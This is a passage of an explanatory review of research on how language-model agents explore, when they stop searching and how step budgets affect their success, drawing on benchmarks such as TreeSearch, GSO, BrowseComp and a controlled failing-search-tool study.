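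The study's title comes from an analysis of Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity. Signals correlated with the model's choice, and with how seldom it had used an element, were strongest in the first layers, while signals correlated with an element's potential were strongest much later, in layer 72. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it takes that potential into account. The evidence is indirect, since a correlation shows where a signal is easiest to detect, not when the model chooses.

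The results for o1 fit the explanation, because o1 reasons at length before each move. The published version of the study also describes a DeepSeek reasoning model that repeatedly reviewed its past attempts in detail. But recipes for the game are easy to find online, and o1 may have remembered more of them.

### Three tasks with traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on three tasks with no real-world content, so that they could not rely on real-world knowledge. Each task was designed so that early success leads away from the best solution. The researchers told each model how many queries it had and asked it to find the highest value. The score is the best value found during the run divided by the best possible value. A query that returns a low value uses up one query but does not lower the score, so an agent has no reason to avoid risky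 queries.

In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve. In each query, it names a number between 0 and 10 and learns the curve's height there. The main version has seven low hills, no higher than 5, and one narrow peak of height 20. An agent that finds a low hill may use the rest of its queries to climb it.

The simple rule for this task uses 80% of its queries to survey the range, dividing it into equal strips and querying a random point in each. It uses the other 20% near the best point it has found.

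In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition, which requires four particular switches to be set correctly. Each of the other 40 depends on two of the remaining switches. An agent can steadily improve its score by changing one switch at a time, but it can't score above 40 without meeting the repeated condition. These changes reveal nothing about that condition until three of its four switches are right.

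Here the simple rule tries random settings for the first half of its queries, then flips one switch at a time in the best setting so far. A random setting has a 1/16 chance of meeting the repeated condition. With 48 queries, the rule tries 24 random settings, so it has a 79% chance of meeting the condition at least once before it starts flipping single switches.

TreeSearch is a branching map of 772 points, each with a hidden value. The agent starts at the root, which has a value of 0, and can query any point next to one it has already seen. Six gateways lead from the root, and five separate chains lead from each gateway. Three of the gateways are traps:

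| | Trap | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gateway | 2 | 1 |
| Next six steps | up 1 each | up 4 each |
| Later steps | up 1 every fourth step | up 4 each |
| Length of each chain | about 40 steps | 11 steps |
| Value at the end | 16 | 45 |

The simple rule picks its next point at random from those it could query, giving more weight to points whose neighbour nearer the root has a high value. If that neighbour's value is v, the point's weight is e^(v/4).

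### A run that ends in a trap

The following run is made up, but it follows the rules of TreeSearch and matches the pattern that JafariRaviz and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The agent can make 36 queries.

| Queries | What the agent looks at | Values it sees | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A good gateway | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A trap gateway | 2 | 2 |
| 3–8 | The first six points of a trap chain | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 |
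| 9–36 | The next 28 points of the same chain | up 1 every fourth step | 15 |

The agent finishes with 15 out of 45, a score of 0.33. Its first eight queries are reasonable because the trap gateway had the higher value and every step down the chain brought an improvement. But the next four steps gain only one point, and by query 12 the agent has tried just two of the six gateways.

A single query below the good gateway would have returned a value of 5, a bigger rise than any the agent had seen. The end of the chain is ten steps from there, and the agent could have turned back as late as query 25 and still reached 45.

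After the eighth query, the simple rule would have chosen among these options:

| Next query | Number of such points | Value of the neighbour | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further down the trap chain | 1 | 8 | 30% |
| Another chain from the trap gateway | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| A chain from the good gateway | 5 | 1 | 26% |
| A new gateway | 4 | 0 | 16% |

The rule gives more weight to the chain that is going well, but it still leaves that chain 70% of the time. Once it has taken two steps down a good chain and found a 9, the next point in that chain has more weight than the next point in the trap. Each further step multiplies the weight by about 2.7, so the rule soon follows the good chain to its end. It escapes traps because it never stops sampling alternatives, even though it contains no instruction to detect them.

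### Scores by budget

JafariRaviz and colleagues ran each model between 40 and 100 times on each task and budget. These are average scores on the main version of each task, with the number of queries in the column headings:

| Agent | Hill 36 | Hill 48 | Tree 36 | Tree 48 | Tree 60 | MaxSat 36 | MaxSat 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
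| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, more reasoning | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Simple rule | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

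The simple rule beat every model in every column. The gap was largest on HillSearch for the small models and on TreeSearch for GPT-5. Invalid queries did not count against the budget, so malformed answers do not explain the gap.

The ten model set-ups that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested on TreeSearch averaged 0.66, about what an agent would get without comparing branches. With 36 queries, an agent that picks a gateway at random and follows one chain as far as it can scores 1 if the gateway is good and 0.33 if it is a trap, which averages 0.67.

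GPT-5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.77 as its budget grew from 36 to 60 queries. The extra queries could have raised the score even if GPT-5 left bad branches no sooner. A trap chain can use up all 36 queries, but an agent with 60 can follow the trap to its end and still have nearly 20 left, enough to reach the end of a good chain from the root, which takes only 12.

The individual scores are less reliable than the general result. In a second version of HillSearch, with the peak in a different place, GPT-5 scored 0.41 with 36 queries and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.83, almost the reverse of their scores in the first version. A model that tends to try certain numbers first will do well when the peak happens to be near one of them. In one of three further versions of MaxSatSearch, GPT-5 beat the simple rule with 36 queries, 0.83 to 0.74.

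JafariRaviz and colleagues checked for this kind of luck by testing only Qwen2.5-7B on 50 random versions of each task. With 48 queries, the model averaged 0.23 on HillSearch, 0.66 on TreeSearch and 0.42 on MaxSatSearch, while the simple rules averaged 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77. The shortfall is well established for this small model, but the evidence for GPT-5 comes from two versions of HillSearch, three of TreeSearch and four of MaxSatSearch.

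GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so the scores don't show how well it could do with more. o1's success in *Little Alchemy 2* suggests that reasoning might have helped, but GPT-5 mini did worse with more reasoning than with almost none. Most of the models scored higher when the same budget was split among several independent runs. A single run could have made exactly the same queries, so this is stronger evidence that the models wasted queries.

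### From puzzles to real work

The simple rules' lead over the models depends little on the exact settings, which weakens the objection that JafariRaviz and colleagues tuned the rules to the tasks. With 48 queries, the HillSearch rule beat every model when its survey took anywhere from half to all of the budget. The other two rules also kept their lead over a wide range of settings.

The choice of rule matters more, because the people who wrote the rules also designed the traps and knew that early success would be misleading. If the highest value lay at the end of a long, unpromising chain, following one branch to the end would work well, and a rule that kept jumping between branches might never get there. Greedy search also does well when early results are reliable. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran an easier bandit test with four buttons, where the best gave a reward 75% of the time and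 the others 25%. Most versions of GPT-4 behaved almost greedily on it and still earned high rewards.

The tasks show that these models don't adapt when early success is misleading, but they can't show how often that happens in real work, where an agent usually has some idea of what to expect. For example, a programmer looking for a login error opens the file named "login" first, and may be right to ignore the other 2,000 files.

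In August 2026, Austin, Suleman and Cheung measured the effect of such expectations in *Semantic Bandits*. They had models choose repeatedly among three options with different rewards, and varied only the options' names. The scores below come from a task about recommending clothes and measure regret, from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

| Agent | Meaningless names | Names that fit the rewards | Names that mislead |
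|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| UCB | 0.15 | – | – |

With meaningless names, both models did about as well as UCB. Meaningful names made them explore less, which helped them avoid bad options when the names were accurate. When the names were misleading, the models often stayed with a poor option and missed a better one that they would have found by trying it once. Exploring little can therefore make a model commit too early in a badly labelled folder, even though it can be efficient in a well-organized one.

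The result for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is also relevant to whether newer models still explore too little. This small model from 2026 matched a standard algorithm without help from the names, but the test was easy, with only three options and no randomness in the rewards. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on a harder test that used Park and colleagues' maps.

Newer models do not all err in the same direction. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) tested 12 of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on a card game in which the player must work out a secret rule. He rated them on a scale from overcautious to reckless and found distinct styles. TreeSearch rewards an agent for going the wrong way, but the card game and Park and colleagues' maps do not, so good results on those two tasks don't show that a model would turn back from a trap.

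## Raising the budget to find where exploration levels off

GPT-5 scored higher on TreeSearch with 60 queries than with 36, but the scores alone don't show whether it explored differently. A more informative test is to keep the model and tasks the same, raise the interaction budget in stages, and record both how many steps the agent takes and how often it succeeds.

Together, the two measurements distinguish three patterns:

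| Pattern | Steps taken as the budget rises | Success as the budget rises |
|---|---|---|
| Soft ceiling | Level off well below the budget | Levels off |
| Saturation | Keep rising | Levels off |
| Binding limit | Keep rising, with many runs ending at the limit | Keeps rising |

A soft ceiling is a depth the agent rarely exceeds, even though its budget allows it. Saturation is the point after which further steps don't improve the agent's results. A limit is binding when it cuts off runs that would have succeeded with more steps.

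A soft ceiling and saturation require different fixes, but success levels off under both, so you can't distinguish them from a chart of success alone. At a soft ceiling, raising the limit helps only if something also makes the agent continue. After saturation, the agent needs better searches, or it should stop sooner to avoid unnecessary ones.

Average step counts can mislead too. If the limit is 100 steps and the average run takes 50, every run may have stopped near step 50, or half may have stopped almost immediately while the other half ran out of steps. It helps to know how many runs ended at the limit, and to count successful and failed runs separately.

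### Stopping with budget to spare

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found an early example of a soft ceiling. It gave agents 102 tasks, each to make existing software run faster. An agent succeeded if the software still worked correctly and ran at least 95% as fast as an expert programmer's improved version. The agent could edit files, run commands and time its own changes.

Shetty and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini and the second version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 with limits of 50 to 400 steps. When the limit was 200 or more, 75% of runs ended before step 100. Few of those runs can have ended early because the agent had solved the task, since with a 400-step limit, o4-mini solved 2.0% of tasks in a single run and Claude solved 5.0%.

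Shetty and colleagues attribute the early endings to laziness, and some of their other evidence fits that explanation. In more than 60% of failed runs, the agent changed at most 15% as much code as the expert did. But the harness limited each run to three hours, and some tasks required a slow software rebuild after each change, so some agents may have run out of time.

It's also unclear whether these agents failed because they explored too little. o4-mini spent most of its steps reading code without settling on a change, while Claude made large changes after little reading. When Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini plans based on the expert's solution, including which files to change, its success rate reached only 5.7%. Much of its difficulty was in writing the code, which more exploration would not have fixed.

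*CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) found that newer models differ in how they respond to a larger budget. Its agents forecast quantities such as the daily number of service requests in New York. Before submitting a forecast, an agent can look up weather, events and similar past cases, run forecasting programs, and save and revise drafts. The budget was 6, 12 or 30 rounds, with up to four look-ups in each.

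As the limit rose from 6 to 30 rounds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made its first forecast later and went from saving an average of 1.00 versions to 1.56. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also waited longer, but its average rose only from 1.02 to 1.13. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, still made its first forecast early and hardly ever saved a second. Each model had its own set of tasks, so these figures show how each one responded to the higher limit, but not which one forecast best.

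Some agents wait until whatever deadline they are given before they answer, so Astra's delay isn't necessarily a sign of better judgement. Qwen's early forecast isn't necessarily premature either.

Extra rounds did help DeepSeek a little. Its forecast error was 0.039 higher with 6 rounds than with 30, compared with an average error of 0.83 across the whole benchmark. Most of the improvement came by 12 rounds. Six rounds were also too few for some tasks. DeepSeek had produced a valid forecast within 6 rounds on 360 of 410 tasks, within 12 rounds on 401, and within 30 rounds on all 410.

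Pan, Yang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that agents stop looking for information after a first forecast. In one version of the task, agents could not gather new outside information after saving a forecast. All three models' forecasts scored higher when they kept access. But the evidence is mixed, because Qwen's average error was also higher with access, and the difference in DeepSeek's error could be due to chance.

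Most models seldom use their access, so the test can show little benefit for them. Of the 15 models that Pan, Yang and colleagues ran with 30 rounds, 12 looked for more information after their first forecast on fewer than a quarter of tasks. The soft ceiling is therefore common on this benchmark, but how much it hurts performance is uncertain.

### Flat success curves

*ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated rooms and asked questions they couldn't answer from the starting view, such as whether a chestnut was inside a glass or behind it. The agents could move, turn and handle objects before answering. Gemini 3.1's accuracy rose quickly as the step limit increased from 5 to 15, began to level off at 15–20, and was nearly flat after 30. It fell slightly with limits above 40.

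This looks like saturation, and Hong and colleagues describe it that way, but it is probably due in part to models stopping early. They also report that models often answered confidently after only a few steps. A run that ends at step 8 is the same whether the limit is 30 or 50. If few runs last beyond 30 steps, raising the limit further will barely change accuracy, even if more exploration would have helped.

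Unless the harness forced an answer at the step limit, the small fall in accuracy when the limit rose from 40 to 50 was probably due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the agent collected redundant or conflicting views. But the instructions told the agent not to answer until it had enough evidence, and they did not mention a step limit. Raising the limit could therefore affect only runs that had reached step 40 without answering. Those runs had not given a right answer, so extra steps could not lower their accuracy.

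Gemini's accuracy levelled off long before it had all the evidence it needed. In tasks like the chestnut one, it was right 52.3% of the time when it explored for itself, while people were right 93.6% of the time. When Hong and colleagues showed it the views from a well-chosen route, it was right 88.0% of the time. The model could usually interpret the evidence but had failed to collect it. Only 43.5% of its runs included views from clearly different positions, compared with 71.8% of people's.

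Even with the well-chosen views, Gemini correctly identified the kind of triangle three objects formed only 44.6% of the time, up from 27.5% on its own. In tasks like this one, accuracy would level off at a low value even if the agent explored perfectly.

Hou, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *InterLV-Search* that the same agents can level off in one search environment and keep improving in another. Their questions require an agent to alternate between text and pictures. One question describes a city's skyline, leads through two pairs of twinned cities, and asks for the colour of a dome in a picture of the last city. The agent searched a fixed collection of about 15,000 entries for 225 of the questions and the open web for another 861.

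With the fixed collection, accuracy stopped improving at about 5–7 interactions. On the open web, the first five interactions improved accuracy greatly for every model, and larger budgets often improved it further, though not steadily for every model. Hou and colleagues explain that the collection contains one intended path to the answer, while the web has other pages to try when a search fails.

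Accuracy levelled off sooner on the fixed collection's questions, but they weren't easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41.3% of them correctly with seven interactions, compared with 46.5% of the open-web questions with ten. Answers in the fixed collection were six links away on average, so an agent that made no mistakes would need about as many interactions as it took for accuracy to level off. Most runs went wrong along the way, and Gemini's last search returned the entry it needed on only 35.6% of these questions. Gemini was right 73.8% of the time when the search returned that entry and 23.5% when it didn't.

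An accuracy curve can't show whether these agents stopped searching or kept searching without success. Saturation is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the GitHub tasks described earlier, where it kept making calls after it had nearly stopped finding anything new.

### Runs that use the whole budget

*Search More, Think Less* (Chen et al., 2026) trained a search agent from the open model Qwen3-30B and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions with short answers. The tests used limits of 50 to 300 steps. Successful runs did not get noticeably longer as the limit rose, and most finished well before it. Most failed runs continued until they hit the limit, whatever it was.

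Raising the step limit from 100 to 300 increased accuracy from about 44% to 48.6%, so the lower limit had cut off some runs that would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent failed mostly because it ran out of steps, not because it answered too confidently.

The extra steps achieved little. Tripling the limit lengthened the average run from 60 to 151 steps but turned fewer than one in ten failures into successes. Up to the first limit, the agent took about 140 steps for each right answer. After that, each additional right answer took roughly 2,000 steps, which is worthwhile only if a step costs less than 1/2,000 of the value of a right answer. Most failed runs reached the limit without being close to success, so the agent's performance had nearly leveled off, although the limit still held it back on a few questions.

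The way Chen and colleagues trained the agent may have made it less likely to give up. They rewarded right answers and gave nothing for wrong ones, but they excluded runs that reached the maximum number of turns from the training calculation. Training could therefore discourage the agent from answering wrongly, but not from running out of turns.

### Why longer runs often fail more

Run length and success are positively correlated on some benchmarks and negatively correlated on others, because several things affect both. Checking whether longer runs succeed more often is therefore a poor substitute for the budget test.

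Hard tasks need more steps, and agents fail them more often. An agent that has found the answer stops, while one that hasn't may continue until the limit. Both effects make long runs look worse. But if some runs end before the agent has explored enough, longer runs will succeed more often. The overall relationship between run length and success depends on which effects are strongest in a given set of tasks.

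Data in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) show that extra steps can help even when longer runs fail more often. The agents answered questions about past conversations, which were stored among 400 irrelevant ones. They retrieved information through LiCoMemory, a memory system they could query repeatedly. Shao and colleagues let every run finish, then calculated how many had reached the right answer within a given number of memory calls.

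| Model | Right within 2 calls | Right within 3 calls | Right within 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 53.6% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

Qwen3-8B finished within two calls in 61.4% of its runs, and 85% of those runs were right. At least another 28.6% took three to five calls. These longer runs added 10.9 percentage points of right answers, so at most 38% of them were right. The success rate fell steeply as the number of calls rose, yet allowing up to five calls gave more right answers than allowing two.

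The true benefit is probably smaller than 10.9 points, because Shao and colleagues counted every run that went over the budget as a failure. If the harness had stopped the agent after two calls and asked for its best answer, some of those answers would have been right.

Comparisons between models are no more reliable, because models also differ in skill. On the GitHub tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made the fewest calls and did worst. On BrowseComp, Chen and colleagues compared their agent with MiroThinker, which also has 30 billion parameters. MiroThinker averaged 206 steps and answered 41.2% of questions correctly, while their agent did slightly better with 60 steps. The first comparison seems to favour long searches and the second short ones, but neither shows how any one of these models would do if it searched for longer.

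### Is there a common ceiling?

The point at which more exploration stops improving accuracy varies across these tests. Accuracy levelled off at 5–7 interactions in one and at 15–30 steps in another, and was still rising between 100 and 300 steps in a third.

The point where exploration levels off also depends on the task and the model, as Sun and colleagues found with short factual questions. Chen and colleagues ran their agent with the 100-step and 300-step limits on several benchmarks. The higher limit added four to five percentage points on BrowseComp but only 0.9 on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 1.6 on WebWalkerQA, which tests finding information within websites.

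In the memory test, Qwen3-235B gained nothing from a fourth or fifth call, while Qwen3-8B was still improving. The larger model needed fewer attempts to find the right material. It finished 90% of its runs within two calls, while the smaller model took five to reach the same share. A stronger model can therefore level off sooner because it has already succeeded. A model can also level off early because it has stopped looking, as Gemini 3.1 seems to have done in the simulated rooms.

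The harness can also limit how much an agent explores. Shao and colleagues also tested HippoRAG, a memory system that returns all its results in a single call. With Qwen3-8B, 58.1% of answers were right whether the budget was two, three or five calls, because the agent had no use for a second call. On BrowseComp, by contrast, the harness helped the agent keep going by having it write a new plan and deleting the earlier history whenever the conversation grew too long for the model to read.

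The amount of exploration in a "step" varies between tests. In the simulated rooms, a step was one movement or action. A round of forecasting could include four look-ups, and the BrowseComp agent averaged about 3.5 tool calls per step. How much each call returns also matters. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of web pages listed by each search from four to eight, with a limit of 100 steps, accuracy rose from 36.6% to about 42%, roughly as much as their agent gained from 200 more steps.

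## Testing whether the decision to stop follows the evidence

Raising the budget shows how much an agent will explore, but not what makes it stop. Suppose a search tool is broken and always returns irrelevant text. An agent can take up to eight actions, the last of which must be its answer. One agent always answers after five results, a second always answers on its eighth action, and a third answers after five useless results in a row. All three finish with only what they knew at the start, so they are right equally often.

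To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change the conditions and count the searches each agent makes before answering:

| When the agent answers | Broken tool, 8 actions | Only the second result useful, 8 actions | Broken tool, 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After five results | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| On its last action | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| After five useless results in a row | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Only the agent in the bottom row responds to the evidence. The difference matters even when success rates are equal, because waiting for the deadline uses extra calls, and an agent that stops at a fixed time may abandon a source that has just started to work.

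### A tool that fails on purpose

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents with a search tool whose failures they controlled. Each question came from HotpotQA and had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent had eight actions, including its answer. The researchers simulated a failure by replacing a search result with a paragraph from another question's collection.

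Every question was run under six schedules, in which the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail at the third result. An agent that gives up at the first failure does badly when the tool later recovers, while one that never gives up uses its whole budget when the tool fails throughout.

At each step, the researchers recorded the agent's judgment, beliefs and action separately. For the judgment, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so it could not affect the run. For the beliefs, they used another copy to ask the model how likely it was to be right if it continued and if it answered immediately. The action was whatever the agent did next in the real run.

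Researchers can use these records to distinguish three explanations for over-search. The agent may fail to identify the results as useless, it may identify them as useless but predict that later searches will succeed, or it may predict no benefit from searching and search anyway.

### Comparing runs at the same step

When a source fails from the start, failures and elapsed time increase together. An agent that answers more often after four or five failures than after one or two may therefore be responding to time rather than to the failures. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored 0.50 on a test of this difference, slightly more than an agent that counted useless results (0.44).

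The main measure, Δ, removes the effect of time by comparing runs at the same step. In one group of runs, the agent has called every result so far useless. In the other, it has called the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Δ is the share of runs in which the agent answers in the first group minus that share in the second, pooled over decisions made after three to six results. It excludes the final action, which is the agent's last chance to answer.

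Take 100 runs in which every result is useless and 100 in which only the second is useful. An agent that answers after five useless results in a row does nothing different in the two groups after three or four results. After five, it answers in all 100 runs of the first group and in none of the second, where only three useless results have come in a row. No runs of the first group are left after that. The average difference is

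Δ = (0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33

An agent that always answers after five results does so in both groups, so its Δ is 0. An agent that waits for its last action also scores 0, because it doesn't answer in either group during the steps that count.

Δ is negative when agents answer more often in runs that contained something useful. That can be sensible, so Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of an earlier useful result from the effect of each further useless one.

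### Recognizing useless results but searching on

Every model with recorded judgments correctly called the failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most also called a paragraph with a necessary fact useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they were not simply calling everything useless. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, at 57%.

After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them without intervention. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

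The smaller models had less to gain. The three with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 15–17% of the time when made to answer after five useless results, and at most 7% of the time when they continued for about 2.5 more calls. They should have stopped under the value-of-information rule, but this judgment relies partly on hindsight. The agents had no way to know that a source that had failed five times never recovered in these runs.

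Mistaken beliefs don't explain the behaviour well, because the models erred in different directions. On a failing source, Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering at once, and Llama 3.1 8B underestimated the value of answering at once. Llama answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering. These estimates are weaker evidence than the one-word judgments, since small models are poor at stating probabilities.

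Δ was negative for all four open models, ranging from −0.02 to −0.11. In the statistical model, each additional useless result lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by one or two percentage points. If an agent stopped because useless results had accumulated, that chance would clearly rise.

### Telling the agents more

Gaps in the agents' basic instructions may partly explain their behavior. The instructions did not mention the budget, the option of answering from memory, or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues added this information in stages. Each cell below gives the success rate over the six schedules, with Δ in brackets.

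| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 19% (−0.11) | 26% (−0.02) | 45% (−0.06) | 51% (−0.07) |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21% (−0.16) | 27% (−0.19) | 42% (−0.32) | 52% (+0.01) |
| Permission and the budget | 33% (−0.18) | 31% (−0.10) | 46% (−0.20) | 58% (0.00) |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | 21% (−0.31) | 27% (+0.09) | 44% (−0.18) | 53% (+0.08) |
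| Permission, the budget and a price per call | 33% (−0.18) | 32% (−0.17) | 46% (−0.19) | 58% (+0.09) |
| A running count of useless results | 36% (−0.24) | 27% (−0.14) | 43% (−0.15) | – |
| Rule enforced by the harness | 24% (+0.33) | 33% (+0.37) | 47% (+0.33) | 57% (+0.33) |

Telling the models they could answer from memory changed little for the two weakest. With this instruction, Qwen3-8B went from searching too long to answering too early. On 55% of the questions whose source recovered after three failures, it answered before it had seen any real results.

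The budget statement came with a counter of remaining actions and a warning that unanswered questions counted as wrong. On a dead source, the three smaller models then gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. This raised their success to about the level of the enforced rule or higher, but Δ remained negative.

Next, the instructions explicitly told the models to stop and answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama and Qwen3-32B partly followed this rule. The other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. With a deduction of 0.05 points per call, as in the earlier worked example, the smaller models still waited for the deadline, and only Qwen3-32B based its decision to stop partly on its judgments of the results.

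The agents might also have lost count, so the researchers wrote each judgment and the running total into the conversation and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The smaller models still did not use the total to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded almost twice as often, but only because it answered early more often, whether or not it had a run of failures.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results fit least well with the assumption that agents do better when their stopping follows the evidence. On 200 questions, it was right 52% of the time with the basic instructions, 61% with the enforced rule and 66% with a stated price. With the price, it answered almost every question, and its stopping barely depended on the evidence. However, small corrections for formatting errors favoured the price condition, and Haiku often knew the answers already. Answering from memory would be much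 less useful on questions such as those about a company's private files.

The agents may have persisted because leaving a source also meant giving up on finding evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a slower backup tool that always worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched to the backup after the first useless result, which was reasonable. Llama had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. Its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

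### Letting the harness apply the rule

Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search actions once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, so the agent can only answer. This guarantees a positive Δ, so the experiment could only test whether success would rise and whether the stopping point would stay the same under a different budget.

Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the rise came from stopping at all, regardless of when. Zhang and colleagues ran a control that replaced the judgments with random signals, with "useless" appearing just as often. The control produced about three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B and about a fifth for Qwen3-8B, and the rest came from stopping at the right time.

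Doubling the budget from eight actions to 16 had different effects under the budget statement and the enforced rule. The three smaller models that were told their budget typically answered on a dead source at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. Qwen3-8B's calls rose from 5.8 to 12.0 per question, while its success rate went from 20% to 18%. Under the enforced rule, Qwen3-8B still typically answered at the sixth action, and its calls rose only from 5.1 to 5.5.

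With a penalty of 0.05 points per call, the best approach combined the budget statement with a version of the rule that uses judgments found in the agent's written reasoning, so the agent doesn't have to be asked for them. This combination beat the budget statement alone by 0.045 points per question for Llama and 0.022 for Qwen3-8B, and made no difference for Qwen3-32B.

The threshold of five suits the failures in the main test, where no source recovered after more than three. When the researchers made a source recover after exactly five failures, the enforced rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%, because it made the models answer just before the evidence arrived. The rule follows the evidence, but a fixed count of failures can't distinguish a source that will never recover from one that will recover later.

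Zhang and colleagues had defined Δ after seeing earlier results, so they could have chosen a measure that happened to fit them. They therefore registered their predictions and tested the four open models on 300 new questions. All 19 tests agreed with the predictions. Δ stayed between −0.03 and −0.09 under the basic instructions and rose to between 0.30 and 0.35 under the enforced rule.

The pattern also held when the three smaller models verified 292 factual claims, where the rule raised success by 13 to 20 points. A random guess is right half the time on that task, so stopping is worth more. When the failing tool returned on-topic paragraphs instead of unrelated ones, the models recognized 84–97% of them as useless but answered after five such paragraphs in a row on 2–23% of questions. Real tools may fail in even less obvious ways.

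### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent in the study whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. Most of its step-by-step judgments were not saved, so Zhang and colleagues compared sources that failed from the start with sources that failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 points more likely to answer when the source had never worked. This difference is within the range of 8 to 19 points that the enforced rule produced for the open models.

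It was incomplete, though. The enforced rule would step in on 65 of 100 questions with a dead source, and on 29 of those, Sonnet 5 without the rule used up its budget before answering, compared with 282 of 284 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule raised Sonnet 5's success on a dead source from 40% to 51%, but its gain of 2.2 points over all six schedules could be due to chance. One model and 100 questions are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the newest models behave like Qwen3-8B.

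More reasoning did not have the same effect. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode made it quicker to answer but no more responsive to failure. When the source was dead, the model answered 97% of questions, up from 11%. But when the source recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before getting any real result, and Δ was 0.01.

Search-R1, a 2025 agent that learned to search through reinforcement learning, made two kinds of error when its search source returned nothing useful. It answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its entire search budget on 45%. It also judged results poorly, calling 89% of real ones useless.

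### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

Search-R1 was also one of four trained agents in SeekBench, a test of how agents handle evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these agents with their base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven collections of factual questions. GPT-4.1 mini labelled the results in 28,493 runs as sufficient or insufficient and as clear or unclear. Evidence counted as good only if it was both sufficient and clear.

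| Agent | Answered without ever seeing good evidence | Saw good evidence but never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained for search | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Together, the trained agents answered without good evidence in 35.3% of runs. They were right 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they didn't. Training made agents much less likely to answer without good evidence, but Search-R1, which did so least often, was also the most likely to withhold an answer after seeing good evidence.

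The exact rates are uncertain. Shao, Lin and colleagues also report that trained agents answered before finding sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs, which doesn't fit the 35.3%. Their instructions for labelling are to judge each result against the search query that produced it. In the *Casablanca* example, a page naming the director would count as sufficient for a search about the film, although it doesn't answer the question about his birthplace. An agent that guessed the city at that point would not count as answering too early.

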